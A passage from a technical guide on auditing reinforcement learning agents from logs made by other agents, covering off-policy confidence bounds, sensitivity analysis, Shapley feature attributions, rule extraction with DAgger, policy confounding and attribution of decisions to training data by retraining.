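W is the run's importance weight, so F(t) estimates the share of the deployed policy's runs with an outcome of t or less. For any one value of t, this is an ordinary weighted average, so the bounds in the table above apply. The auditor bounds F at several values of t, with failure rates that add up to at most δ. Because F never falls as t rises, these bounds also limit it between those values. Together, the bounds form a band that contains the whole curve with probability at least 1 − δ.

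Suppose the share of deliveries finished within 10 minutes is between 80% and 89%, and the share finished within 12 minutes is between 91% and 97%. The share reaches 90% somewhere between 10 and 12 minutes, so the 90th percentile is in that range. If each interval has a 2.5% chance of missing the true share, this conclusion has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. The auditor can use the same band to bound the median, the variance or the average of the worst cases, and all these bounds hold simultaneously.

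Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a recommendation system and a navigation task. Although the method covers every property of the distribution at once, its bounds on the mean were competitive with those from a method built only for the mean. For the variance, it often needed a tenth of the data that a specialised method needed. Properties that depend on rare extreme outcomes took more data to bound tightly than the median. A bootstrap version gave much tighter intervals, but without the guarantee.

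Bounding a rule's error rate requires simpler methods. If the rule is that the robot goes through the yard unless it is raining, the auditor can query the deployed policy at each logged junction and record how often it departs from the rule. The error rate is the average of these departures, reweighted for how often the robot reaches each junction. The first junction of a trip needs no reweighting, because the robot has not yet made a choice that could affect where it is. The auditor should count errors by trip, since choices within a trip are not independent.

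Some claims compare rates between groups, such as how often the robot overrides warnings on late trips and on other trips. Each rate is a ratio of two averages. If late trips with an override make up 3% to 5% of all trips, and all late trips make up 20% to 25%, the override rate on late trips is between 3 ÷ 25 = 12% and 5 ÷ 20 = 25%. The auditor needs a similar range for other trips before claiming a difference.

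Ranking features by importance takes more care. Suppose a feature's importance is the share of the deployed robot's choices that would change if someone altered that feature. If the intervals are 25–35% for the deadline, 17–27% for the forklift's distance and 2–8% for the battery, the battery ranks last, but the other two could be in either order. An interval for the difference between their scores, calculated on the same trips, might settle their order even though the separate intervals overlap. With ten features there are 45 such differences, and a claim about the full ranking relies on all 45 intervals being correct at once.

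The mathematics behind these steps is older than its use on explanations, and an auditor should keep the two apart:

| Claim | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss rate | Bound on a weighted average | Established |
| 90th percentile of delivery time | Band on the whole distribution | Established by Chandak and colleagues |
| Error rate of a rule | Bound on a weighted average of the rule's mistakes | Established bound, extended to explanations by analogy; the rule must be fixed in advance |
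| Override rate on late trips | Bounds on two averages, then division | Simple arithmetic on established bounds |
| Ranking of features | Simultaneous intervals for differences | Extension by analogy; each score must be an average over independent runs |

The last condition excludes scores from a model fitted to the whole log. Such a score has no simple formula for its error. An auditor can bootstrap it by refitting the model to each resample, but the result is not guaranteed to be valid.

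### Testing many explanations

Auditors usually test several explanations, such as rain, deadlines, battery level and time of day, and report whatever fits. If 20 candidate claims each have a bound with a 5% failure rate, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The reported claim is quite likely to be one whose bound is wrong, because an unusually good fit is often partly luck.

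The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the allowed failure rate by the number of claims. If each of twenty claims has at most a 0.25% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%, whether or not they are independent. For the robot's near-miss rate, the correction raises the empirical Bernstein bound only from 11.1% to 12.4% and the normal approximation from 9.5% to 10.4%, although the approximation is less trustworthy at such small failure rates. The band from Chandak and colleagues needs no further correction for extra questions about the same outcome, but it does not cover questions about a different outcome or a subgroup of trips.

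Bonferroni's correction requires an accurate count of the claims, including the ones the auditor discarded. An auditor who got the idea from browsing the logs may not have that count. In that case, the auditor can search for explanations in one half of the log and test the chosen one on the other half. With 5,000 trips left for testing, the normal bound on the near-miss rate is 10.1%, so splitting the log loosens the bound about as much as correcting for 20 claims.

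It is also better to choose between explanations by their lower bounds than by their estimated accuracy. An explanation that is right in all of ten on-policy records has a 95% lower bound of 74%, while one that is right in 900 of 1,000 has a lower bound of about 88%, so the second is the better choice. Kuzborskij and colleagues argue the same for choosing between policies, where they found that relying on the estimates alone could lead to large losses. Their lower bound, for self-normalised weights, multiplies the estimate by a factor that is 1 when the policy being evaluated is identical to the one that generated the data and falls as the two diverge. Using it to choose between explanations is again an analogy.

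The search-engine method of Jagerman and colleagues replaces the current policy only when the new one's lower bound is above the current one's upper bound. They allow each bound at most a δ chance of failing, so they put the chance of a harmful switch at no more than 2δ. But the method trains the new policy on the same log that it uses for the comparison, and it repeats the comparison after every search. The proof relies on a bound for a policy fixed in advance, so it is not clear that the 2δ limit still holds under either practice.

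An explanation that makes a claim about every starting state needs an even stronger guarantee, because an interval that holds on average may fail for a particular starting state, such as one loading door. Wang and colleagues credit a 2026 paper by Luo and colleagues with the first off-policy intervals that hold for all starting states simultaneously.

### What the interval leaves out

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a narrow interval above the old policy's performance suggests that deployment is safe, while a wide one suggests that the data cannot support confident claims. The advice about wide intervals is sound, but the advice about narrow ones depends on assumptions that don't affect the interval's width.

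The human drivers crossed the yard only when it was empty, so they had near-misses on only 2% of yard trips. The reweighted estimate of 1.8% has a normal bound of 2.4% and an empirical Bernstein bound of 3.5%, both below the true rate of 8.2%. More trips would bring both bounds closer to 1.8%. Recorded logging probabilities would prevent this error. Chandak and colleagues prove that their bounds remain valid with these probabilities, even when the old policy acted on information unavailable to the new one.

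Recorded probabilities can be wrong. Suppose last year's software recorded a 20% chance of choosing the yard, but a separate safety module then cancelled half of those choices, so the true probability was 10%. The auditor would give yard trips a weight of 4 instead of 8 and corridor trips 0.25 instead of 0.22, and would report an estimate of 4.2% with a normal bound of 4.9%. In this case the auditor could detect the problem, because the weights average 0.63 when they should average 1.

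The environment may also have changed since the log was made. Chandak and colleagues allow for this by assuming that no point on the outcome curve has moved by more than some amount, and widening the band by that amount. If the auditor accepts that a new site can raise the near-miss rate by at most two points, a bound of 9.5% becomes 11.5%. The auditor cannot tell from the old site's log whether two points is enough.

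For gradual change, one method is to fit a trend to past data and project it forward. In a simulated recommendation system whose users' interests drifted over 1,000 episodes, confidence bands that ignored the drift failed to contain the new policy's future results, and the error was large when the drift was fast. Bands that followed the trend did better but were wider, and needlessly wide when nothing had changed.

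### Bounds for hidden causes

An auditor who suspects a hidden cause can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. A standard version for single decisions, the marginal sensitivity model, assumes that the hidden cause multiplied or divided the odds of the recorded choice by at most a factor of Γ (gamma). If Γ is 1, nothing hidden influenced the choice.

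In the drivers' log, the odds of choosing the yard are 1 to 9. With Γ = 2, the odds on any particular trip could have been anywhere from 1 to 18 to 2 to 9, which means a probability between 5.3% and 18.2%. The trip's correct weight is then somewhere between 4.4 and 15.2, instead of exactly 8. In the worst case, every near-miss happened on a trip with the largest possible weight, and the other trips had lower weights that keep the average correct. The same calculation for the corridor adds a little more. Altogether, the highest possible near-miss rate is:

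0.34% + 1.46% × Γ

This gives 1.8% for Γ = 1, 3.3% for Γ = 2 and 4.7% for Γ = 3. The auditor still has to add a margin for sampling error. If the operator's limit is 5%, the conclusion that the robot is safe enough holds until Γ reaches about 3.2.

The right value of Γ cannot be determined from the log, so the auditor has to ask people who know the work whether something unrecorded could have tripled a driver's odds of crossing the yard. Anyone who had watched the drivers look before crossing would say yes. In fact, the drivers never crossed a busy yard, so no finite value of Γ is large enough. Because the log contains no crossings of a busy yard, the auditor needs new data.

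Longer runs make the problem much harder because a hidden cause can act at every step. If it can multiply a run's weight by up to 1.1 at each step, it could multiply the weight by up to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, over 50 steps. Sensitivity bounds are therefore most informative for claims about one or a few decisions.

### Inspecting the records that matter most

Gottesman and colleagues (2020) argue that error bounds are often too wide to use or depend on assumptions that real data violate. Their method, mentioned earlier as a check on coverage, flags influential records for expert review, meaning those whose removal changes the estimate by more than 5%.

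With ordinary importance weights, removing one yard near-miss from the two-route log lowers the estimate of 8.2% by about 0.08 percentage points, an influence of 1%. In the log with only ten night trips, removing a single night near-miss with a weight of 400 lowers the estimate by 4 percentage points, an influence of 49%. An expert who checked that record might find a faulty sensor or confirm that the near-miss was real. Either way, the auditor would learn that about half of the reported rate came from one trip.

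The researchers first tried the method on a tumour-growth simulator, where they could calculate the true answer. They evaluated a policy of giving chemotherapy for 15 months and then stopping. With plenty of data, the method flagged nothing, and the estimate was within 1% of the truth. With less data, the estimate was off by 38%, and the method flagged a sequence of records that ended where the log had no example of the policy's next action. In two further cases, it flagged records for review. These records were typical of how patients respond in the case where the error was 8%, and extreme outliers in the case where it was 23%. The researchers predict that an expert would tell these two cases apart, but no clinician reviewed them.

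A doctor reviewed the real data, which came from intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy under evaluation recommended whatever doctors had most often done for the 50 most similar patient states. The test log contained 6,863 transitions from one decision to the next, drawn from 346 patient stays. The method flagged six of these transitions.

One of the six, with an influence of 29%, showed a sharp drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, so the doctor concluded that the reading was a measurement error or a brief, unimportant dip. When the researchers replaced it with the last normal value and recalculated, the record was no longer influential. In another flagged record, a patient deteriorated suddenly but seemed to receive treatment only at the next time step. The doctor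 attributed this to a wrong time stamp, and moving two doses of fluid one step earlier removed that flag too.

An interval alone would not have revealed either mistake. The bootstrap might have produced a wide interval, because some resamples would leave out the influential record and others would include it twice, but it would not have shown that the blood pressure was wrong. Reading six of the 6,863 records also takes little work. However, the intensive-care test does not show that the corrected estimate is closer to the truth, since nobody knows how the policy would have performed on those patients. Correcting only the flagged records can also introduce bias. If reviewers miss similar errors that push the estimate the other way, the result may look cleaner but be less accurate, so an auditor who finds a wrong time stamp should search the whole log for others.

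Influence also depends on the estimator. On the same simulated patients, three versions of importance sampling each had a different set of most influential runs. A clean result therefore applies only to the estimator the auditor used.

More seriously, the method can examine only what is in the log. In the unlucky log where none of the ten night trips had a near-miss, removing any one of them barely changes the ordinary weighted estimate, so the method flags nothing even though the estimate is about half the true rate. The auditor can at least tell from the empirical Bernstein bound of 40% that the log settles very little. Neither approach works on the drivers' log. Each yard near-miss has an influence of about 4.4%, just under the threshold, and an expert who read all 20 records would find them accurate. The log is misleading because the busy crossings that the drivers decided not to make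 left no records to inspect.

Gottesman and colleagues present their method as a complement to error bounds, and these examples support that view. An auditor who reports an interval can also list the most influential records and an expert's assessment of each.

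## Building feature attributions, rule models and behaviour summaries from logs

The estimates and bounds so far were for rates, such as how often the delivery robot has a near-miss. Most explanation methods produce other outputs, such as a score for each feature of the robot's situation, a short set of rules, or a few selected runs. An auditor builds all of these from recorded situations. If another agent generated those situations, the explanation can be wrong even if the auditor queried the deployed policy about every one.

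### Dividing credit among features

*Feature attribution* scores how much each feature of an agent's situation influences a decision. Many methods use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players of a game. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can win a vote together, but none can win alone, so each gets a third of the credit.

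To calculate a player's Shapley value, imagine the players joining one at a time in a random order. Each player's credit is the change in the payoff when they join, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i)]

Here v(C) is the payoff that the group C achieves together. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions: the scores add up to the total gain, interchangeable players score the same, a player who never makes a difference scores zero, and a player's score in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's scores in each.

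To explain a policy's choice, the features become the players, and the payoff is the probability of the chosen action. The difficulty is in defining v(C) when some features are hidden, because a policy needs a complete input. Beechey and colleagues fill in the hidden features by averaging:

v(C) = average of π(a|S) over the policy's own visits to states S that match the current state on the features in C

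Suppose this year's robot keeps its speed at a forklift crossing whenever it is late and slows down whenever it is on time, whether or not a forklift is near. Last year's robot usually fell behind in the afternoon, when most of the forklifts were running, so lateness and forklifts go together in its log. This year's robot meets all four combinations equally often. Out of 100 crossings each:

| Situation | This year's visits | Last year's log | Does this year's robot keep its speed? |
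|---|---|---|---|
| Late, forklift near | 25 | 45 | Yes |
| Late, no forklift | 25 | 5 | Yes |
| On time, forklift near | 25 | 5 | No |
| On time, no forklift | 25 | 45 | No |

An auditor wants to explain why the robot kept its speed when it was late and a forklift was near. The values of v are:

| Known features | From this year's visits | From last year's log |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
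| Deadline only | 100% | 100% |
| Forklift only | 50% | 90% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

With this year's visits, learning the deadline adds 50 percentage points whether it comes first or second, and learning about the forklift adds nothing, so the deadline scores 0.5 and the forklift scores 0. With last year's log, the deadline adds 50 points if it comes first but only 10 if it comes second, for a score of 0.3. The forklift adds 40 points if it comes first and none if it comes second, for a score of 0.2.

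The auditor with last year's log would therefore wrongly conclude that a nearby forklift makes this robot more likely to keep its speed. Both calculations use the same policy and differ only in the records used to fill in the hidden deadline.

### Realistic and unrealistic inputs

The forklift would also score 0.2 if this year's robot itself usually met forklifts when it was late, even though the robot would still be ignoring them. Some researchers therefore prefer the *marginal* method, which fills in a hidden feature without regard to the known ones, to the *conditional* method, which averages over matching situations. Under the marginal method, the auditor who knows only that a forklift is near draws the deadline from all 100 logged crossings. The robot is late at half of them, so the forklift scores 0 with either set of records.

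Marginal scores still depend on the log. If the robot were late at 90% of the logged crossings, it would keep its speed at 90% of them, and the deadline's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

The main objection to the marginal method is that it evaluates the policy on combinations that may never occur. Suppose a forklift is near at half of all crossings, and a warning sounds at exactly those crossings. Robot A slows down for the warning, and robot B slows down for the forklift in its camera image. The two robots behave identically at every crossing they meet. The marginal method scores the features using each robot's responses to a warning with no forklift and to a forklift with no warning. It gives the warning 0.5 and the forklift 0 for robot A, and the reverse for robot B. But neither robot met these combinations in training, so its responses to them may be an accident of how its neural network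 extrapolates and have no bearing on any decision it has made.

The conditional method uses only realistic combinations and gives each feature 0.25 for both robots. It therefore cannot distinguish A from B, although only A will fail to slow down if the warning breaks. It can also credit a feature that the policy does not use, as in the forklift example.

The choice of method should depend on the claim. A claim that the robot responds to the warning and not to the forklift is about what the robot would do if one were present without the other, so the auditor has to vary them separately, preferably using combinations that could really occur. For example, the auditor can fairly test a broken warning, but not a robot that is in the corridor and the yard at once. The conditional method suits a claim about how well someone could predict the robot's choice from one feature, provided that the averages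 come from the deployed robot's own visits.

### FastSVERL

Exact Shapley values require a lot of computation because the number of feature groups doubles with every added feature. Beechey and Şimşek developed FastSVERL, which estimates conditional Shapley values with two neural networks. The first network receives a situation with some features masked and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Situations that look the same after masking can have different probabilities, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is v(C). The second network learns scores that agree with the first network's values for random groups of features. A final adjustment makes the scores add up to the correct total.

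They tested the method on Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code and receives clues. The smallest version, Mastermind-222, has two-letter codes, a two-letter alphabet and two guesses. It has only 53 states and 8 features, so the exact values are known, and the networks' mean squared errors fell below 0.01. On versions with 24 to 36 features, the networks settled after roughly a million training updates or fewer, and the larger games did not clearly need more. Settling does not show that the scores were accurate, and nobody can calculate exact values for those games to check them. In one example from the largest version, the recent guesses that narrowed down the code scored highest, and the unused guess slots correctly scored about zero.

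FastSVERL can also explain outcomes by estimating how much reward the agent would lose if it had to choose its action in one state without some of the features. Learning these values from the agent's stored training experience took fewer updates than learning them from new runs. Beechey and Şimşek note that this works only if the stored experience covers the relevant states.

Explanations go out of date when the policy changes. In another experiment, the explanation networks trained alongside the agent. Their errors rose sharply when the policy was changing fastest if they were updated only once or twice for every policy update, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50 updates.

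Both networks need states that the explained policy visits. If the agent cannot make new runs, Beechey and Şimşek train the networks on its replay buffer, which contains records from earlier policies, and weight each record:

loss ≈ average over the buffer of [π(aₜ|sₜ) ÷ πₜ(aₜ|sₜ)] × ℓ(sₜ)

Here π is the policy to be explained, πₜ is the policy that chose the recorded action, and ℓ(sₜ) is the network's error in state sₜ. Over 20 runs in Mastermind-222, weighting the buffer gave the first network a lower error than using it unweighted, but using the final policy's own data gave a lower error still.

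Further tests used a Gridworld with seven states, in which the agent looks for the shortest way to an exit. Using the raw weights gave worse results than using no weights. Dividing the weights by their sum within each training batch gave the best results from the buffer, so Beechey and Şimşek did this in all their off-policy experiments. They also tried *clipping*, which limits how far a weight can be from 1. Clipping usually makes training steadier, but here it increased the error, and tighter limits increased it more.

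### What the FastSVERL weights correct

The exact correction for a mismatch in states is a ratio of state frequencies, the explained policy's divided by the buffer's. Beechey and Şimşek begin their derivation with this ratio, but they do not know either frequency, so they use a ratio of action probabilities instead. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what this substitution does. If b is the policy that produced a record in state s, the average weight there is:

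Σₐ b(a|s) × [π(a|s) ÷ b(a|s)] = Σₐ π(a|s) = 1

The sum covers the actions that b could take. It equals 1 if these include every action that π could take in that state and π was fixed before the data were collected. The error ℓ(s) depends on the state and not on the recorded action, so weighting does not change how much each state counts on average. The same holds for a buffer from many policies, because each record is weighted using the policy that produced it.

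This is because the robot chooses an action after it has reached a state, so that action's ratio cannot correct how often the robot gets there. That correction requires the ratios for its earlier actions or an estimate of the occupancy weights described above.

In the crossing example, suppose last year's robot kept its speed half the time in all four situations, while this year's robot always keeps its speed when it is late. Of the 45 logged crossings where the robot was late and a forklift was near, about half get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0, so they still count as about 45 crossings. The totals for the other three situations also stay about the same, so the forklift still scores 0.2. State-frequency weights would be 25 ÷ 45 = 0.56 for the common situations and 25 ÷ 5 = 5 for the rare ones. Each situation would then count as 25 crossings, and the forklift would correctly score 0.

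The calculation fits the Gridworld result for unadjusted weights, which should do worse than no weights if they add noise without changing the average. It does not explain why the normalised weights helped in both games.

Normalising the weights may explain this. Suppose a batch contains one record from each of two states. The first has a weight of 1, and the second has a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so both average 1. After normalising, the second record makes up two-thirds of the batch or none of it, which averages one-third instead of a half. States where the old and new policies differ most therefore count for less. Many of these probably come from early in training, so the weighted data would look more like the final policy's. This effect shrinks as batches grow.

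The two conditions on the calculation may also have failed. If an earlier policy could not take the final policy's action in some state, the average weight in that state is below 1, which again reduces the influence of states where the policies disagree. The final policy learned from the same buffer, so it was not fixed before the data were collected.

The three upper limits in the clipping test were almost the same, at 1.99, 1.995 and 1.998, but the lower limits, at 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002, differed by up to a factor of five. The differences in error therefore probably came from records that should have had weights near zero, which also suggests that the method benefits from almost discarding some records.

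The formula is in Beechey and Şimşek's final conference version of December 2025, and there appears to be no later revision. Researchers could test whether normalising is responsible for the gain by counting how often the final policy visits each of the 53 states, then comparing the exact state weights with the action weights at several batch sizes. If it is, the gain should shrink as batches grow. Until someone runs this test, an auditor should not rely on these weights to make last year's situations represent this year's.

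### Rule models

A *rule model* is a decision tree or a list of if-then rules that imitates a policy and is simple enough to read. Its *fidelity* is how closely its choices match the policy's, which also depends on the situations used to measure it. Suppose last year's log does not record whether the robot was late. The best simple rule an auditor could find for this year's robot would then be "it keeps its speed when a forklift is near". This rule is right at 90% of the crossings in last year's log but only 50% of those this year's robot meets.

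Even a tree with high fidelity on the deployed policy's own runs can fail when it controls the robot. Suppose the policy steers back whenever the robot drifts towards a wall, so promptly that the log contains almost no drifting. A tree fitted to that log may learn only to drive straight ahead. It will match nearly every recorded choice, but when it drives, a small error will take the robot towards the wall, and the tree will have no rule for steering back. This is the compounding of errors described earlier, with the tree as the new policy.

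A method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced, collects the missing situations:

1. Fit a tree to the policy's choices in the recorded situations.
2. Let the tree control the robot, preferably in a simulator, and record where it goes.
3. Query the policy for the action it would take in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, fit a new tree and repeat.

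The second round would include situations near the wall, each labelled with the policy's decision to steer back. DAgger also provides the tree's error rate in the situations the tree reaches, which the tighter bound on compounding errors requires. The auditor needs to query the policy and run the tree, but does not have to let the policy control anything.

A competent robot's log contains few of its corrections, so letting the tree drive is a good test of whether its rules include everything that keeps the robot safe, even if the auditor never intends to use the tree for driving. But a small tree has room for only a few rules, and some of them may now describe situations that the deployed robot never enters, which could lower the tree's fidelity in everyday situations. The auditor should report fidelity both in the situations the deployed policy visits and in those the tree visits.

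Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, used DAgger to extract rules from policies with continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate. Their method divides the states into regions and fits a linear formula for the action in each one. It starts with states from the policy's own runs, groups similar ones, and adds random noise to create nearby states for the policy to label. The grouping keeps common states from dominating the fit, which helps the rules work in unusual states. However, it also means that the training error does not show how often the rules disagree with the policy in use.

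On Mountain Car, the hill-climbing problem, the method reduced the policy to two rules that performed as well as the original. Across nine control tasks, with nine runs per task, its rules earned at least as much reward as those from three other methods, except on one task, where they earned slightly less and the difference was not significant. Ordinary decision trees and one of the other methods, RuleFit, sometimes earned less than 75% of the original policy's reward, even though the researchers had combined them with DAgger too.

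Lower error on test data did not always mean higher reward, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute to small deviations building up over a run. The effect can be severe in tasks such as balancing a double pendulum, where a slightly wrong push can topple it. They also warn that the rules may drift from the policy if nobody can query it, and an auditor who has only logs cannot.

Their rules could also reveal weaknesses in the original policy. They mirrored some rules, so that a response on one side also applied on the other, and let the mirrored rules override the policy. In a simulated swimming task, this improved performance in 61% of tests, by up to 4.2%. A rule model can therefore help find faults in a policy, although a rule that improves on the policy no longer describes it.

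### Summaries made from selected runs

A simpler way to explain an agent is to show people a few of its runs, but the choice of runs determines what the summary leaves out. Suppose an auditor shows the ten most dangerous trips from a thousand. Last year's robot had 19 near-misses and this year's has 82, but both summaries would contain ten, so a viewer could not tell that near-misses had more than quadrupled.

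Choosing typical trips has the opposite problem. Ten trips drawn at random from last year's log have an 83% chance of including no near-miss. To represent this year's robot, the auditor should select trips with probability proportional to their importance weights. On average, eight of the ten trips would then be in the yard. The clips would still show only how last year's robot behaved, which may differ from what this year's would do.

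A clip also doesn't show what the robot would have done in a slightly different situation, which often distinguishes two possible reasons for its behaviour. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated search-and-rescue agents. Some agents explored every room before clearing any rubble ("search"), while others cleared rubble as soon as they found it ("rescue"). The researchers had programmed these strategies, so they knew the correct explanations.

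GPT-4 explained the agents' decisions from one of three inputs. The first was a decision path, which is the list of conditions that a fitted decision tree applied in that situation. The second was a set of recorded states and actions, and the third contained no record of the agent's behaviour. A human expert then checked 20 explanations of each kind. These are the results for ambiguous situations, in which both strategies would lead to the same immediate action:

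| Input | Search: strategy identified | Search: next action predicted | Rescue: strategy identified | Rescue: next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Recorded states and actions | 0% | 5% | 60% | 80% |
| No behaviour record | 0% | 30% | 70% | 80% |

For the search agents, the language model predicted the next action less accurately with the recorded excerpts than without them. The excerpts were compatible with two strategies, and the model inferred the wrong one. A decision path indicated the right strategy because it checked for unexplored rooms and never for rubble. When rescue agents were pursuing a short-term goal, however, the model predicted the next action correctly in 75% of cases with excerpts, compared with 40% with decision paths.

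The tree had learned from many more records than the excerpts contained, so the comparison does not show that rules are a better format than excerpts. Zhang and colleagues fit the tree with DAgger, which requires the agent's choices in situations that the tree reaches, although they describe their method as needing only observed states and actions. An auditor with a fixed log from another agent could not use DAgger. Zhang and colleagues also found that people without specialist knowledge struggled to spot false statements in the explanations, so asking viewers whether a summary seems right is a poor check.

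### Habits that work only on familiar paths

Records from the deployed agent would solve many of these problems, but they can mislead in another way. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes *policy confounding*, in which an agent's routine creates a correlation that holds only while the agent keeps to that routine. The agent may learn to rely on this correlation.

The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal. A signal that appears only at the start shows which goal is correct, so the agent has to keep track of which signal it saw. It gains 1 point for reaching the correct goal, and loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one and 0.1 for every step. A trained agent may always take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From the second step onwards, its location then shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and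 still reach the correct goal every time.

The researchers tested this by adding ice that made agents slip from one path to the other. They trained the agents with PPO, a method that learns only from the current policy's runs. Early in training, the agents' scores improved both with and without ice. Once the agents had settled on particular paths, their scores on the ice fell, because agents that slipped could no longer choose the correct goal. The ice only pushed the agents into situations that were possible in the original maze but that they had stopped visiting.

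Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from runs by older policies, did well in both mazes when they could store 100,000 experiences. When they kept only the latest 10,000, their scores on the ice fell as well, since nearly all of those experiences came from similar policies. Continuing to take random actions 10% of the time prevented the decline. Random actions also helped the PPO agents in this maze, but not in a second task, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door.

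Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that the risk also depends on how training scores each action. Training can score an action by its Q-value, which is the expected future reward, or by its *advantage*, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the situation as the agent represents it. Suppose an agent in the key task takes the best action 90% of the time but represents its situation only by location. When it is next to the door, it has the key 99.9% of the time. Moving towards the door has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the rare visits without the key do not make the move less likely. The corresponding advantages are 0.006 and −0.994, so a visit without the key has well over a hundred times as much influence as a visit with it.

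In all three simple environments that Suau tested, agents trained on advantages coped with unfamiliar paths, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, as most PPO software does, removed the benefit. Suau suggests that this rescaling explains why the PPO agents in the earlier paper failed even though they used advantages. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

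The 2025 paper also tested directly what the agents relied on. In the maze with the coloured signal, Suau gave each policy the same history twice, once with the signal's colour reversed, and measured how much the policy's action probabilities changed. After 100,000 training steps, the agent trained on Q-values largely ignored the signal except at the start, while the signal affected the other agent's choices throughout the maze.

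Fitting an explanation to an agent's usual paths cannot reveal this difference. If green always goes with the upper path, the agent could be heading for the green goal because it remembers the green signal or because it is on the upper path, and both explanations fit every run. A decision tree could use either feature and have perfect fidelity. Conditional Shapley values would give both features the same score, as they did for the warning and the forklift. But only an agent that remembers the signal will reach the correct goal after slipping on the ice.

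To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor needs situations in which the signal and the path disagree. Records from other agents or from early in training may contain some, and the auditor can query the deployed policy on them. Reweighting is right for estimating how often the deployed agent does something, but the auditor should not use it here. The agent never visits these situations, so their correct weights would all be zero, and reweighting would remove the only records that can distinguish the two explanations.

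## Tracing decisions to training data recorded from other agents

One claim in the delivery robot's audit report was that the robot learned to ignore forklifts from recordings of human drivers, made in weeks when no forklifts were running. Reweighting, feature scores and rule models cannot establish this kind of claim, because they do not examine how the policy was trained. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns only from recorded behaviour and does not act in its environment until it is deployed. An explanation can then identify the records responsible for a decision, even though other agents produced all of them.

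### Retraining without part of the data

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, find the responsible records by removing some and training again. They used 60 runs by other agents in a small grid-world with goals and lava, 717 recorded runs of the Atari submarine game Seaquest, and 1,000 of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The method has five steps:

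1. Encode each trajectory. A neural network that models sequences turns it into a list of numbers.
2. Cluster the trajectories. An algorithm groups those with similar numbers, and it found 10 clusters in the grid-world, 8 in Seaquest and 10 in HalfCheetah. Some matched recognisable behaviours, such as falling into lava.
3. Summarise the data. Combining the trajectories' numbers gives one summary for the full data set and one for the data without each cluster.
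4. Retrain. For each cluster, train a new agent on everything else, with the same algorithm, settings and starting weights.
5. Attribute the decision. Find the retrained agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's in the situation in question. If several tie, pick the one whose data summary changed least, and attribute the decision to the cluster it lacked.

In one grid-world example, the agent moved right, and the method attributed this to a cluster that included trajectories from other parts of the grid. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that distant experiences can influence a decision. But the method removes a whole cluster, so the distant trajectories may have contributed nothing. Removing only the trajectories that pass through the agent's cell, and then only the others, would show whether the distant ones affected the decision.

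### What a second team could reproduce

In a reproducibility study of *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) repeated the original work and added two Atari games, Breakout and Q\*Bert. They had the original code only for the grid-world and wrote the rest themselves.

One of the original claims was that removing a cluster never gives an agent with a higher estimated value at the start of a run. The new results supported this in three of the five environments:

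| Environment | Value with all data | Values with one cluster removed | Claim supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world | 0.307 | 0.287 to 0.305 | Yes |
| Seaquest | 3.57 | 2.01 to 3.54 | Yes |
| Breakout | 0.812 | 0.764 to 0.811 | Yes |
| HalfCheetah | 3.36 | 3.30 to 3.53 | No, 7 of 10 were higher |
| Q\*Bert | 1.075 | 0.962 to 1.118 | No, 2 of 5 were higher |

The original paper's figures also include exceptions, with higher values for two of the eight retrained agents in Seaquest and three of the ten in HalfCheetah. Even a lower value shows only that the missing data helped the agent overall, not which data produced a particular decision.

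In the grid-world, Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed the claim that clusters match recognisable behaviours. In Seaquest, they found one of the three behaviours that the original paper had named, and in HalfCheetah they found none. They also confirmed the grid-world example of distant trajectories, though sometimes only after several attempts, because the clusters varied between runs. Without the attributed cluster, the agent valued all four directions equally, so the cluster had given the agent its preference for moving right.

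Both teams also asked people which trajectories best explained a decision. In the original study, ten participants chose an attributed trajectory 70% of the time. In the repeat, twenty participants did so about 72.5% of the time, but guessing would have scored 50% because two of the four options were attributed trajectories. They identified all the attributed trajectories in about 63% of cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues judged the samples too small to support the claim. Larger samples would still show only whether the attributions seem plausible, since participants could not know what the agent had learned from.

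The reproduction also has weaknesses. Training outside the grid-world was short because computing power was limited. In Q\*Bert, 93% of attributions went to a cluster whose removal reportedly changed none of the agent's actions, which the method's rule should not allow. The discrepancy may be due to an error in the code or the table.

### Whether the retrained agent is comparable

Attribution by retraining assumes that the new agent differs from the original only because of the missing records, which may not hold in Seaquest. Each of the eight retrained agents in the original study chose a different action from the original agent in 90–94% of situations. Two agents choosing at random among Seaquest's 18 actions would disagree 94% of the time. Deshmukh and colleagues do not report how often an agent retrained on all the data would disagree with the original, so the missing cluster may explain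 little of the difference.

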